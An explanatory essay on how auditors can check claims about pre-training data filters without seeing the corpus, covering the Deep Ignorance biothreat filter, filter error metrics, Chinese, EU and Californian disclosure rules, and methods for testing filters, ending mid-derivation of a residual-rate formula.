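# Auditing Pre-Training Data Filters Without Seeing the Data

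## Data filters, confidential corpora and the claims an audit can test

A language model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in its pre-training corpus, a body of text that often holds hundreds of millions of documents. Much of that text comes from the open web, and some of it is material the developer does not want, such as depictions of child sexual abuse, private personal details, pirated books, and laboratory methods useful for a biological weapon. Developers therefore run a filter, a procedure that keeps or removes each document, over the corpus before training. The filter may use a list of words, a list of hashes (short digital fingerprints of known files), a trained classifier that scores each document, or several of these in sequence.

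Regulators increasingly ask for evidence that such filters work. The provider, meaning the organisation that holds the corpus, runs the filter and trains the model, is usually unwilling or unable to show anyone the text. An auditor, the outside party who checks the provider's claims, must then rely on other material, most obviously the filter specification. This is everything that defines the filter apart from the data: its rules, lists, thresholds, code and classifier weights (the numbers a classifier learned in training). How much an auditor can learn from the specification depends on the claim being tested, and a provider who says it filtered its data may be making as many as five claims at once.

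### A filter from end to end

Few providers publish a filter in enough detail to follow. EleutherAI, a research group that built a public filter, wrote in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that some companies had reported filtering for safety, but none had described its method or the amount of text it removed. In the full paper, also called *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to keep a model ignorant of "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning facts about viruses and laboratory technique that are fairly harmless in themselves but close to what a bioweapon maker would need. They started from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such facts, whose makers had also collected 24,453 scientific papers containing them and 66,360 papers on general biology.

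The first stage is a word list. O'Brien and colleagues gave 15,231 of the proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, and asked it for technical terms unlikely to appear in ordinary writing. In a second pass, they checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They then kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers came from the proxy papers. That left 6,178 terms, ranging from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics".

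A plain text search then looks for those terms in all 409,935,485 documents of the corpus. Documents with fewer than two of them, 91.58% of the total, stay in the corpus without further checks. The remaining 8.42%, about 34.5 million, can go on to the second stage, a classifier called ModernBERT-Large, which is small by the standards of language models. O'Brien and colleagues had trained it on 198,184 examples: the labelled papers; versions of them rewritten as lectures, exams and articles; and web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter removes the whole document.

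The designers set that threshold very low because they preferred to remove too much. In the annealing data, a second corpus of 89 million documents for the last phase of training, the classifier removed 4.96% of documents at a threshold of 0.0105 and 2.02% at 0.5. In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate the stages with three sentences. The filter keeps one about Albert Camus because it contains no listed term. The other two go to the classifier, which keeps advice to cover a cough so as not to spread pathogens and removes a text that begins to list the steps for creating a pathogen.

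The stages can be combined in different ways. The "strong" version skips the classifier and drops every document the word list catches. The "weak" version does the same for the main corpus and uses the classifier only on the annealing data. The version that takes the most computation runs both stages on both corpora, and it used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went into generating synthetic examples for the classifier. Running the classifier on the documents took roughly 0.25% of the training computation, so anyone with access to the corpus could rerun the finished filter with little computation.

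### Counting a filter's errors

A filter can keep a document it should remove or remove one it should keep. Suppose the same filter runs on two corpora of a million documents each.

| | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Should go, removed | 900 | 90,000 |
| Should go, kept | 100 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable, removed | 9,990 | 9,000 |
| Acceptable, kept | 989,010 | 891,000 |
| Prevalence | 0.1% | 10% |
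| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| Residual rate | 0.01% | 1.1% |

Prevalence is the share of documents in the unfiltered corpus that the filter should remove. Recall is the share of those documents that it removes, and the false positive rate is the share of acceptable documents that it removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that the filter should have removed. The residual rate is the share of documents in the filtered corpus that the filter should have removed.

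Recall and the false positive rate are the same in both columns, but precision and the residual rate are very different because they depend on prevalence, which is a property of the corpus. They therefore can't be calculated from knowledge of the filter alone.

With real filters, recall and the false positive rate also vary with the kind of text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested their word list on labelled documents from the WMDP collections, it had a recall of 98.02% and a precision of 58.28%. Adding web pages to the test left recall almost unchanged but cut precision to 44.02%. More than a third of the documents in their test split were proxy documents, surely a far higher share than on the open web. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the corpus itself, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They looked at a few removed documents, including a news item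 on oil prices during Covid, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about disguising code. They inferred from the finished model's poor biology scores that recall was high enough.

### Why providers withhold the corpus

Commercial secrecy is the reason companies give most openly for withholding training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law on training-data disclosure, and argued in its complaint that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law requires only a high-level summary of the datasets, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The court declined to suspend the law while the case continues, and PPC Land reports that the judge found xAI's trade-secret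 argument too abstract. Even so, a company that sues over a summary is unlikely to release the underlying documents voluntarily.

Copyright gives companies a second motive for secrecy. EleutherAI names the risk of litigation, alongside competition, as a reason they keep quiet about pre-training. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a legal letter from American publishers to Common Crawl, the non-profit whose web archive is used in many corpora. The article also notes that the *New York Times*, in its suit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3. A plaintiff in such a case might well want a list of documents prepared for an auditor.

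Privacy and safety would limit access to training data even if companies had no competitors or lawsuits to worry about. Web crawls collect the names, addresses and medical histories of people who never agreed to it, and each new reader adds to their exposure. Some of the text is also hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues could publish most of their work because their target was a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, but they still redacted parts of the prompts that defined that target. A provider filtering out real weapons knowledge would also have to withhold part of its specification.

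Child sexual abuse material is the hardest case because it is illegal to possess, so an auditor cannot ask for a copy. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items from its AI training data to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had compared the data with hashes of known material and says it removed the matches before training. It also says it set the matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage were false positives. Clearinghouse officials complained that the reports lacked any detail about where the material came from. An outsider cannot calculate the precision or recall of Amazon's filter from the number of reports alone.

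All of this applies most strongly to the removed documents. An auditor would want to sample them to see what the filter catches, but they are the part of the corpus most likely to be private, dangerous or criminal.

### Five claims

A provider's statement that it filtered its data can mean any of the following.

1. Specification claim: the filter, as written, targets what the rule says must go.
2. Accuracy claim: the filter's error rates on this corpus are within stated limits.
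3. Execution claim: the provider ran the described filter on the whole corpus and carried out its decisions.
4. Training-use claim: the provider trained the model on the filtered corpus and on nothing undisclosed.
5. Effect claim: the trained model lacks the knowledge or behaviour that the filter was there to prevent.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. For example, a developer might implement a rule against instructions for culturing dangerous pathogens with a word list that covers the subject thoroughly, but only in English. The specification matches the rule, but if a fifth of the corpus is in Spanish and Chinese, recall may still be very poor. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged a similar gap in a commercial text classifier. It said the company Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose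 content. Workado had claimed a wide range of training material, but according to the FTC, the model could effectively classify only academic writing.

Even with an accurate filter, a provider may not finish removing the data. It might measure excellent error rates on a sample, then process the corpus in 5,000 files, of which 300 fail and pass through unfiltered. Or the filter might mark documents for removal that nobody deletes. Common Crawl shows that agreeing to remove material does not always mean deleting it. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, explains that the foundation cannot edit its archive files once it has published them, so it responds to publishers' requests by filtering later crawls and hiding the addresses from its public search tools. Tobitt writes that, according to *The Atlantic*, articles from publishers who had asked for removal were still available. Skrenta,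 who runs the foundation, denies misleading anyone and calls this standard practice in web archiving. On either account, a publisher who searched the index and found nothing would have learned little about what the files contained.

Even if a provider has a properly filtered corpus, the model may have been trained on something else. The provider might filter everything and store a clean copy while the training job keeps reading from the old folder. A later batch of data could also go unfiltered. In Deep Ignorance, the annealing corpus was rich in academic papers, which made up the great majority of what the filters removed from it. A provider that filtered only the main corpus would therefore have exposed the model to a high concentration of the targeted material at the end of training. Regulators have accused companies of misdescribing their training data. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision,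 a maker of facial recognition software, claimed to have trained on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people and computer-made variants of them.

Finally, a provider may do all of this properly and still end up with a model that has the knowledge the filter was meant to remove. The model may have learned it from documents the filter missed, or pieced it together from harmless ones. A user can also supply it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models knew little about the target subject but could use the information when it was included in the prompt. A failed knowledge test doesn't prove that the filter worked either, because a small model may fail a biology test simply because it learned little of anything.

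### Careful, careless and dishonest providers

How much evidence a claim needs depends on what the provider might have done wrong. In the case of the 300 failed files, a careful provider counts documents before and after the run, notices the gap and repairs it. The auditor's main worry is then a mistake of judgement, such as a badly chosen threshold, and an honest account of the procedure provides much of the evidence needed. A careless provider sincerely believes that the filter ran on everything but has never checked. Its assurance is weak evidence, though its logs are probably genuine, and the auditor can find the gap by reconciling the counts or re-running the filter on a sample.

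A dishonest provider can fabricate its logs. It can also show the auditor a good filter and use a worse one, or prepare a clean sample for inspection. Evidence from such a provider is useful only if the provider could not have fabricated it. One tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes a dataset without revealing it, so that nobody can swap the data later.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, draw similar distinctions for audits of AI companies in general. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements. At the second, the auditor can detect negligence, partly through access to subsets of the training data, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The third should expose most concealment, and the fourth is meant to detect deliberate deception by a company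 with ample resources. They roughly estimate that a first-level audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and that audits at the upper two levels cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible, so an auditor then had a much better chance of catching negligence than determined deception.

### What an auditor may receive

The least a provider can give an auditor is a written description of the filter, and even an honest description may leave the filter undefined. O'Brien and colleagues, who are more open than most, say in one sentence that a document goes to the classifier if it contains "two or more" listed terms, and imply "more than two" in the next. Their example about coughing seems to contain only one. Applied to 400 million documents, these three thresholds would send different sets of documents to the classifier.

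An auditor who has the filter's code and weights can run the filter on any text and see what it does, but learns nothing about the text in the corpus. Alternatively, the provider can let the auditor submit documents and receive the filter's decisions, or ask for figures about the corpus, such as how many documents scored just under the threshold. If the provider computes the answers, the auditor has to trust it to report them accurately.

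Proofs are meant to remove that dependence. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An attestation is a signed report of which program ran, produced by hardware that runs the program in isolation (a trusted execution environment). Both suit the execution and training-use claims. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs as future research, since they could let rights holders confirm, without seeing confidential material, that a developer trained on their work. However, a proof covers only the statement it was built for, so a valid proof that a provider ran a filter does not show that the filter works.

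The last possibility is to test the finished model, which an auditor can often query without the provider's help. This is the natural way to test the effect claim, but it gives indirect evidence at best about the other claims. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026) tests for particular datasets in a model's training by examining its outputs. Its results for commercial models are only exploratory, because there is no public record of what those models trained on.

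## What the law asks of a filter and what an inspector can check

Lawmakers can require a provider to describe its filter, to run one, or to achieve a measured result, such as keeping the share of prohibited documents left in the corpus within a set limit. An inspector has very different things to check under each requirement.

A duty to describe a filter covers at most the specification claim. An inspector can judge whether the description is clear and whether the filter targets the right material, but a provider that honestly describes a bad filter still complies. A duty to operate a filter covers the execution claim. A provider breaches it by leaving part of the corpus unfiltered, but not by using a poor filter. Only a duty to reach a result depends on how well the filter works. This duty covers the accuracy claim if the inspector measures the corpus, and bears on the effect claim if the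 inspector tests the finished model.

A rule may require all training data to pass through the filter. But the rules in China, the EU and the American states give inspectors little beyond the provider's own records to check the training-use claim, which is that the model learned from the corpus they inspected.

### China's numerical limits

China has the most detailed rules of the three. The main text is GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so companies have no general legal duty to follow it. It is probably more influential than that status suggests, because one of its stated purposes is to support the official filing and registration of AI services that can shape public opinion.

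Providers must remove "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means material that poses any of 29 listed risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or obscenity, and spreading false and harmful information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern the rights of individuals, including privacy and reputation. No separate entry covers technical knowledge of weapons, though a catch-all for content prohibited by other laws might cover some of it. Many of the entries call for political or legal judgement. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a news article harms the national image, and any error rate they measured would depend on whose judgement they used.

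The standard first sets a limit for each source of data. Before collecting from a source, the provider must check a random sample of it, and if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it must not collect from that source. After collection, the provider must sample again and apply the same limit. A source can be a domain name, a data supplier, an open-source dataset "or the like", and the choice between these can change the result. For example, a dataset might draw equally on 1,000 websites, 40 of which contain only prohibited material. Tested as a single source, the dataset is 4% prohibited and passes. If the provider tests each domain separately, it must drop all 40.

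All training data that gets this far must then go through a filter. The standard lists keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as possible methods, but this clause sets no minimum recall or precision. An appendix marked "for reference" describes a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly, with at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks in the first group and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose what the other 7,500 entries cover. O'Brien and colleagues used 6,178 terms for hazardous biology alone. The library need not cover commercial violations or individual rights, although under the appendix, classifiers should cover every listed risk.

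The same appendix describes two checks on the result, and the data must pass both.

| | Manual check | Technical check |
|---|---|---|
| Sample for each type of data, such as text or images | At least 4,000 items | At least 10% of the data |
| Who or what judges each item | A person | Keywords, classifiers or similar tools |
| Share that must be acceptable | 96% | 98% |

The manual check estimates the share of bad items left after filtering. It allows 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, and a sample that size can easily miss rare material altogether.

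A ceiling on the residual rate is a weak requirement for a filter, because a corpus may be under the ceiling before any filtering. A corpus with 0.1% prohibited documents should pass the manual check with no filter. The source limit allows at most 5% prohibited documents, or 50,000 in a corpus of a million. A filter that removed about 10,400 of them and nothing else would bring the residual rate down to 4%, with a recall of only 21%. The check also pools all the risks, so a provider could pass with every terrorist manual still in its corpus, as long as such manuals were rare.

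The technical check uses a far larger sample and a stricter limit, but its result depends on the tools. If the inspector reuses the provider's keywords and classifier, almost everything will pass, however poor those tools are, because they will miss the same documents again. The appendix does not call for different tools. Used this way, the check is better evidence for the execution claim. If the provider's own filter flags 3% of the data that supposedly went through it, some of that data must have skipped the filter. But the 2% tolerance is generous. With a filter that flags 5% of raw text, unfiltered text could make up 40% of the final corpus before the check failed.

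China's standard applies to providers and serves as a reference for government departments and third-party evaluators, so a provider can carry out these checks on its own data. To check the 5% source limit, an assessor draws at least 10% of the provider's assessment records and verifies the proportion reported in each. The manual check requires someone to read the training data. The standard can set a measured result because it assumes this access, which providers are very reluctant to give. If the provider does the reading, an outsider receives only a percentage. In *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), its English edition of the standard, the Georgetown University research centre CSET also doubts whether the stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

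The State Administration for Market Regulation also sets a target for the finished model. At least 90% of its sampled output must be free of the 29 risks and of two more that concern unreliable answers in specialised services. The appendix describes a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing this. This test comes closest to checking the effect claim, but a pass would not show that the filter was responsible. The standard also recommends further training on safety examples, which could teach a model to avoid prohibited answers even if it had learned from prohibited text.

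A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, deals specifically with pre-training and fine-tuning data. China issued the final version in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the full text by that November. The available draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), puts more emphasis on records. It would require providers to label every sample with its origin, such as a web address, screen the data for the 29 risks and record the results. Evaluators would then inspect the processing logs, check that they were complete and valid, and compare sampled web data with the recorded addresses.

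Such records would help an inspector find an unscreened batch, which the percentages in GB/T 45654 might hide. They would be less useful against a provider willing to forge its logs. The draft also separates identifying risky samples from filtering them out, and it requires only that providers do the filtering "adequately".

### The European duty to describe

European law has no comparable numbers. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025).

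The form has a field on filters, where the provider gives a general description of the measures it took to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law. The Commission gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples, and mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work as their main targets. It calls such measures "advisable" where the data is likely to contain illegal material. A provider that had removed nothing could apparently complete the field by saying so, though it might be breaking copyright or data protection law.

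The field covers only illegal content. Virology papers are legal to publish, so a provider that filtered them out to make its model safer would not have to mention it there. The form also excludes data choices the provider made for other reasons, such as improving the model's abilities.

The answer need not be precise either. The Commission says that providers do not have to disclose specific details of their internal practices or trade secrets, and in its notice it promises to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". It might well be enough for a provider to say that it uses blocklists and classifiers. An auditor could not tell from that which words were on the list, what threshold the classifier used or how often it was wrong.

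The rest of the form reveals little more about the filter. Providers give the amount of text in one of three ranges: under a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. They report the size after processing, so a reader cannot work out how much the filter removed. They must also list the largest 10% of the web domains they collected from, by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. An outsider could search that list for notorious sites, but a site's absence might only mean that it supplied too little content to make the list.

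The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may verify that a provider has filled in the form correctly. According to the notice, it will not check whether specific content went into the training data. A provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Providers also have to keep more detailed technical documentation for the authorities. Annex XI of the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, still only requires them to describe how they curated the data (for example, by cleaning and filtering), the number of data points, and their measures for detecting unsuitable sources. An inspector could compare the reported number of data points with the provider's processing logs.

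### Five published summaries

The public summaries varied widely in quality in the first months. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026, when the duty to publish already applied to new models but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, the companies they checked first. They found four from smaller providers, and a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the form but was not presented as a summary.

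They assessed these with 242 questions, each about one piece of information. One assessor scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 and weighted it by importance, and another checked the scoring. "Transparency" combines scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" reflects how easily a reader can find and understand the information. Only 17 questions concern the data-processing part of the form, which covers both removing illegal content and respecting copyright holders' objections.

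| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Transparency of data-processing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | 100% |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) | 98.7% |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | 92.0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 52.0% |

The overall figures need some caution. Blankvoort and colleagues describe them as averages of the scores for each part of the form, but the published numbers do not quite match those averages. For SmolLM3's usefulness, a plain average of the parts is about 70%, while the table gives 86%. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between Phi-4 and the rest. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered in its document that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations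 pertaining to personal information".

An auditor of filters can learn more from the perfect scores than from the poor ones. The assessors worked from the published documents, so a score of 100% for data processing means that the provider answered the questions fully and clearly. Apertus and Bria may have excellent filters, but their summaries would have scored just as well if their filters missed half of what they were meant to catch.

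### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can now go beyond the public summary in two ways.

The Commission's first power is to request documents. Under Article 91, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, it may request the technical documentation that the Act requires, or "any additional information that is necessary" for assessing compliance. This could plausibly include the filter's code and processing logs, and perhaps even a sample of the data. But the Commission would have to connect its request to a duty in the Act, and the main duty here is to provide a description. It could argue that it needs the logs to check whether the description is true, but it would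 have a harder time arguing that it needs them to check whether the filter is good. A provider that refuses a request for information risks a fine for the refusal alone, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this to assess compliance or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access that includes source code, model weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to change the system's state during a test. It can ask for all the access the provider's employees have, and can require the provider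 to switch off logging so the company cannot watch the test.

These powers allow strong tests of the effect claim, because an expert who has the weights and is free to experiment can probe what a model knows far more thoroughly than an ordinary user could. However, the regulation does not mention the training corpus. Its list of what an inspector can access is open-ended, but every item on it concerns access to the model. It is also unclear whether "source code" includes the code of a filter that ran months before the model existed.

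The Act also has a gap before a model's release. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before release. A provider might therefore train a model on unfiltered data and use it internally without a clear duty to provide a summary.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler says that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety obligations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that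 some of the questions covered protection against model theft, the access companies give outside evaluators, and monitoring of models after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright law. It chose companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Nothing in Euractiv's account suggests that it asked how well any company's filter works. Many companies still publish little or nothing about their data, so the AI Office has started by getting them to describe it.

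### The EU Code of Practice and American state laws

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's chapter on safety and security is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, lists filtering and cleaning training data among the Code's examples of safety measures that "may be appropriate". ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also says that a provider's safety measures "can include" such filtering.

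A signatory to the Code commits to reducing its model's risks to an acceptable level before going further, but it assesses those risks itself and can choose measures other than a filter. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks before releasing the model. An inspector could ask a company that relies on filtering to justify that choice, but the Code sets no error rate or sample size for judging the filter.

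Since January 2026, California's training-data law, AB 2013, has required a summary closer to the European one. It has twelve categories, one of which covers cleaning, filtering and other changes to the data. xAI is fighting the law in court. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls early compliance "broad and vague" at best. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists general kinds of data, such as public internet sources, licensed datasets and user data.

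Orr's more basic objection is also that asking for more detail of the same kind would not help much. Developers build datasets through a long series of improvised decisions, which they later document as a tidy sequence. A reader might learn that a company used a toxicity classifier, but not why it chose a particular threshold or what it gave up by doing so. Those reasons would help an auditor judge a careful provider's choices, but they would not show that the filter ran on the whole corpus.

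Even the duty to publish a high-level summary is still in dispute. The federal appeals court for California heard xAI's challenge on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

American states have also begun to regulate the most capable models directly, through laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's law on AI safety measures. According to Huxiu, the main disclosure duties under these laws begin when a company deploys a model, while assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits give regulators some indirect control over development. Huxiu mentions no requirement to filter pre-training data and no standard for such filters. An auditor might still examine a filter if the developer had included it in its own safety plan, but would then be checking whether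 the company had kept its own commitment.

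## What an auditor can learn by reading and testing the filter

An auditor who has the complete filter specification can settle much of the specification claim by reading it. The word lists and the classifier's labelling instructions show which kinds of material the filter targets, and the code shows which documents it examines. The filter might skip scanned PDFs because it cannot extract their text, or pass every document in languages its classifier wasn't trained on. It might also exempt sources the provider trusts, such as a licensed collection of journals. Exempting journals could matter more than any threshold, because the Deep Ignorance filters removed mostly academic papers from the annealing data.

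The code also determines the threshold and what happens to a document that exceeds it. Some filters cut a single sentence, while others drop the whole document or every page from the same website.

What an auditor can learn by reading a filter depends on its type. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) sorts most toxicity filters into lists of blocked web addresses, word lists and classifiers. Word lists are the easiest to judge, because an auditor can read them line by line. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran a list of hate-speech terms over ordinary web pages, and "married to" was among its five most frequent matches. Anyone reading that list could have guessed that it would match a lot of harmless biographical text. A list of blocked addresses is harder to judge, because it gives no information about the sites that stay in. According to *Toxicity of the Commons*,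 such lists may work well against pornography but do not directly address other offensive text. An auditor can learn almost nothing from reading a classifier's weights and has to run the classifier instead, but it may still contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger.

The auditor should also find out whether the same document always gets the same decision. A word list always gives the same decision, and a classifier nearly always does, although small numerical differences between machines can change the decision on a document that scores almost exactly at the threshold. A language model that judges each document may answer differently from one run to the next, and a commercial service can change without notice. *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that the classifiers developers use have often been closed commercial products. Google SafeSearch, for example, filtered the data for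 Gopher, an earlier language model. A provider that relies on such a service may have no weights to give the auditor. If an auditor later reruns the filter and gets different decisions, it will be hard to tell whether the provider misreported something or the service changed.

A prose description leaves most of these points open. The technical report for Google's Gemma, as Stranisci and Hardmeier quote it, says only that the filtering includes "both heuristics and model-based classifiers". That description would fit both a list of fifty swear words paired with a crude English-only classifier and a carefully tested system in thirty languages. An auditor with the code and weights can run the filter on a document and see the result.

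### How much developers disclose

Developers rarely publish anything close to a runnable filter, although some of them rely on filtering for safety. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) lists filtering among five current safeguards against extreme misuse, such as chemical or biological attacks by non-state actors. Yet OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, describes the filter in one sentence in its account of pre-training. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing its GPT-4o filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. The sentence does not include a threshold, an error rate or the amount of text removed.

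A companion paper from OpenAI, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that the company downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. If OpenAI chose which documents to keep at random, this roughly halved the number of hazardous documents from those datasets but, unlike filtering, left their share of each dataset about the same. For GPT-5, OpenAI mentions "rigorous filtering" and a combination of its Moderation API (a content-checking service) and safety classifiers. An auditor could infer from these statements that OpenAI targets hazardous biology and sexual content involving minors, but could not reconstruct any of the filter's individual decisions.

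Surveys suggest this is fairly typical. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored the public documentation of 41 language models. For the 27 that have public weights but are not fully open, the documentation explained the purpose of data processing in 14 cases and the methods in 10. None of the 27 had public training code. All 14 fully open models met every criterion on data processing. The documentation gave the mix of languages in the corpus for only two of the 41 models, and the mix of subjects for three. A reader who knew that a filter worked only in English would therefore usually not know how much text it left unchecked.

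Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 earlier technical reports and found no mention of harm filtering for ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. They also found that developers had become less open over time. C4, a large web corpus that predates the current secrecy, came out in filtered and unfiltered versions, which let outsiders compare them.

These surveys cover only public information. A regulator may receive more but still have to trust the provider's account. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must describe their filtering method in their model documentation, but *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* argues that this "relies exclusively on trust", because the AI Office would investigate only after someone reported or detected an infringement.

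### Testing the filter on the auditor's own documents

An auditor with a working copy of the filter can measure its errors directly. The auditor collects documents, decides which ones the rule excludes, runs the filter on them, and calculates recall and the false positive rate. The acceptable documents should include difficult ones, such as a news report on an outbreak or a textbook chapter on vaccines, because almost any filter can separate a virology paper from a recipe. A second person should label the documents independently. If the two people often disagree, nobody can state an error rate very precisely.

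The auditor can also look for weak points by altering a document that the filter removes and noting which changes reverse the decision. The auditor might translate the document, rewrite it as a forum post, misspell the key terms or split it in two. If an English word list misses every translated document, the auditor can report a serious gap without seeing any of the corpus.

A fair test uses documents that the filter was not trained on. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier partly on papers from the WMDP collections, which an auditor of a biology filter would probably use first. Testing on the same papers would make the filter look better than it is. A provider that knows the test documents in advance could also deliberately train its classifier on them, so the auditor should keep them private and change them between audits.

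Small tests also give imprecise results. If a filter removes 380 of 400 prohibited documents, its measured recall is 95%, but its actual recall on documents of that kind could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. If it removes 10 of 1,000 acceptable documents, its actual false positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Testing more documents will narrow these ranges, though labelling them takes expert time.

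Testing more documents won't correct an auditor's estimate of recall if the mix of documents differs from the mix in the provider's corpus. Suppose a filter catches 99% of hazardous scientific papers but only 60% of forum posts that explain the same methods in everyday language. If papers make up 90% of the auditor's prohibited documents, measured recall is about 95%. If papers make up only 30% of the prohibited documents in the corpus, recall there is about 72%, and the filter misses nearly six times as large a share as it did in the test. The auditor's overall figure is wrong even though the recall measured for each kind of document is correct.

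Reporting recall separately for each kind of document helps, but only for kinds the auditor has thought of. Filter developers have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of its 2022 image generator. OpenAI first asked people to label images that a classifier had flagged, which reduced false positives but could not reveal prohibited images that the classifier missed.

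To find prohibited images that its classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of its labelled data and noted which prohibited examples they tended to miss. It then searched its full collection of hundreds of millions of unlabelled images for similar ones and had people label the results. An auditor could repeat the training step with its own documents, but would need the corpus to do the search.

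### From error rates to what stays in the corpus

Even exact error rates on the provider's corpus would not give the auditor the residual rate, which also depends on prevalence. Take a corpus of N documents, with prevalence p, recall r and false positive rate f. It contains pN prohibited documents, of which the filter misses a share of 1 − r, so p(1 − r)N of them stay. It also contains (1 − p)N acceptable documents, of which (1 − p)(1 − f)N stay. Dividing the prohibited documents that stay by all the documents that stay, N cancels out:

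residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

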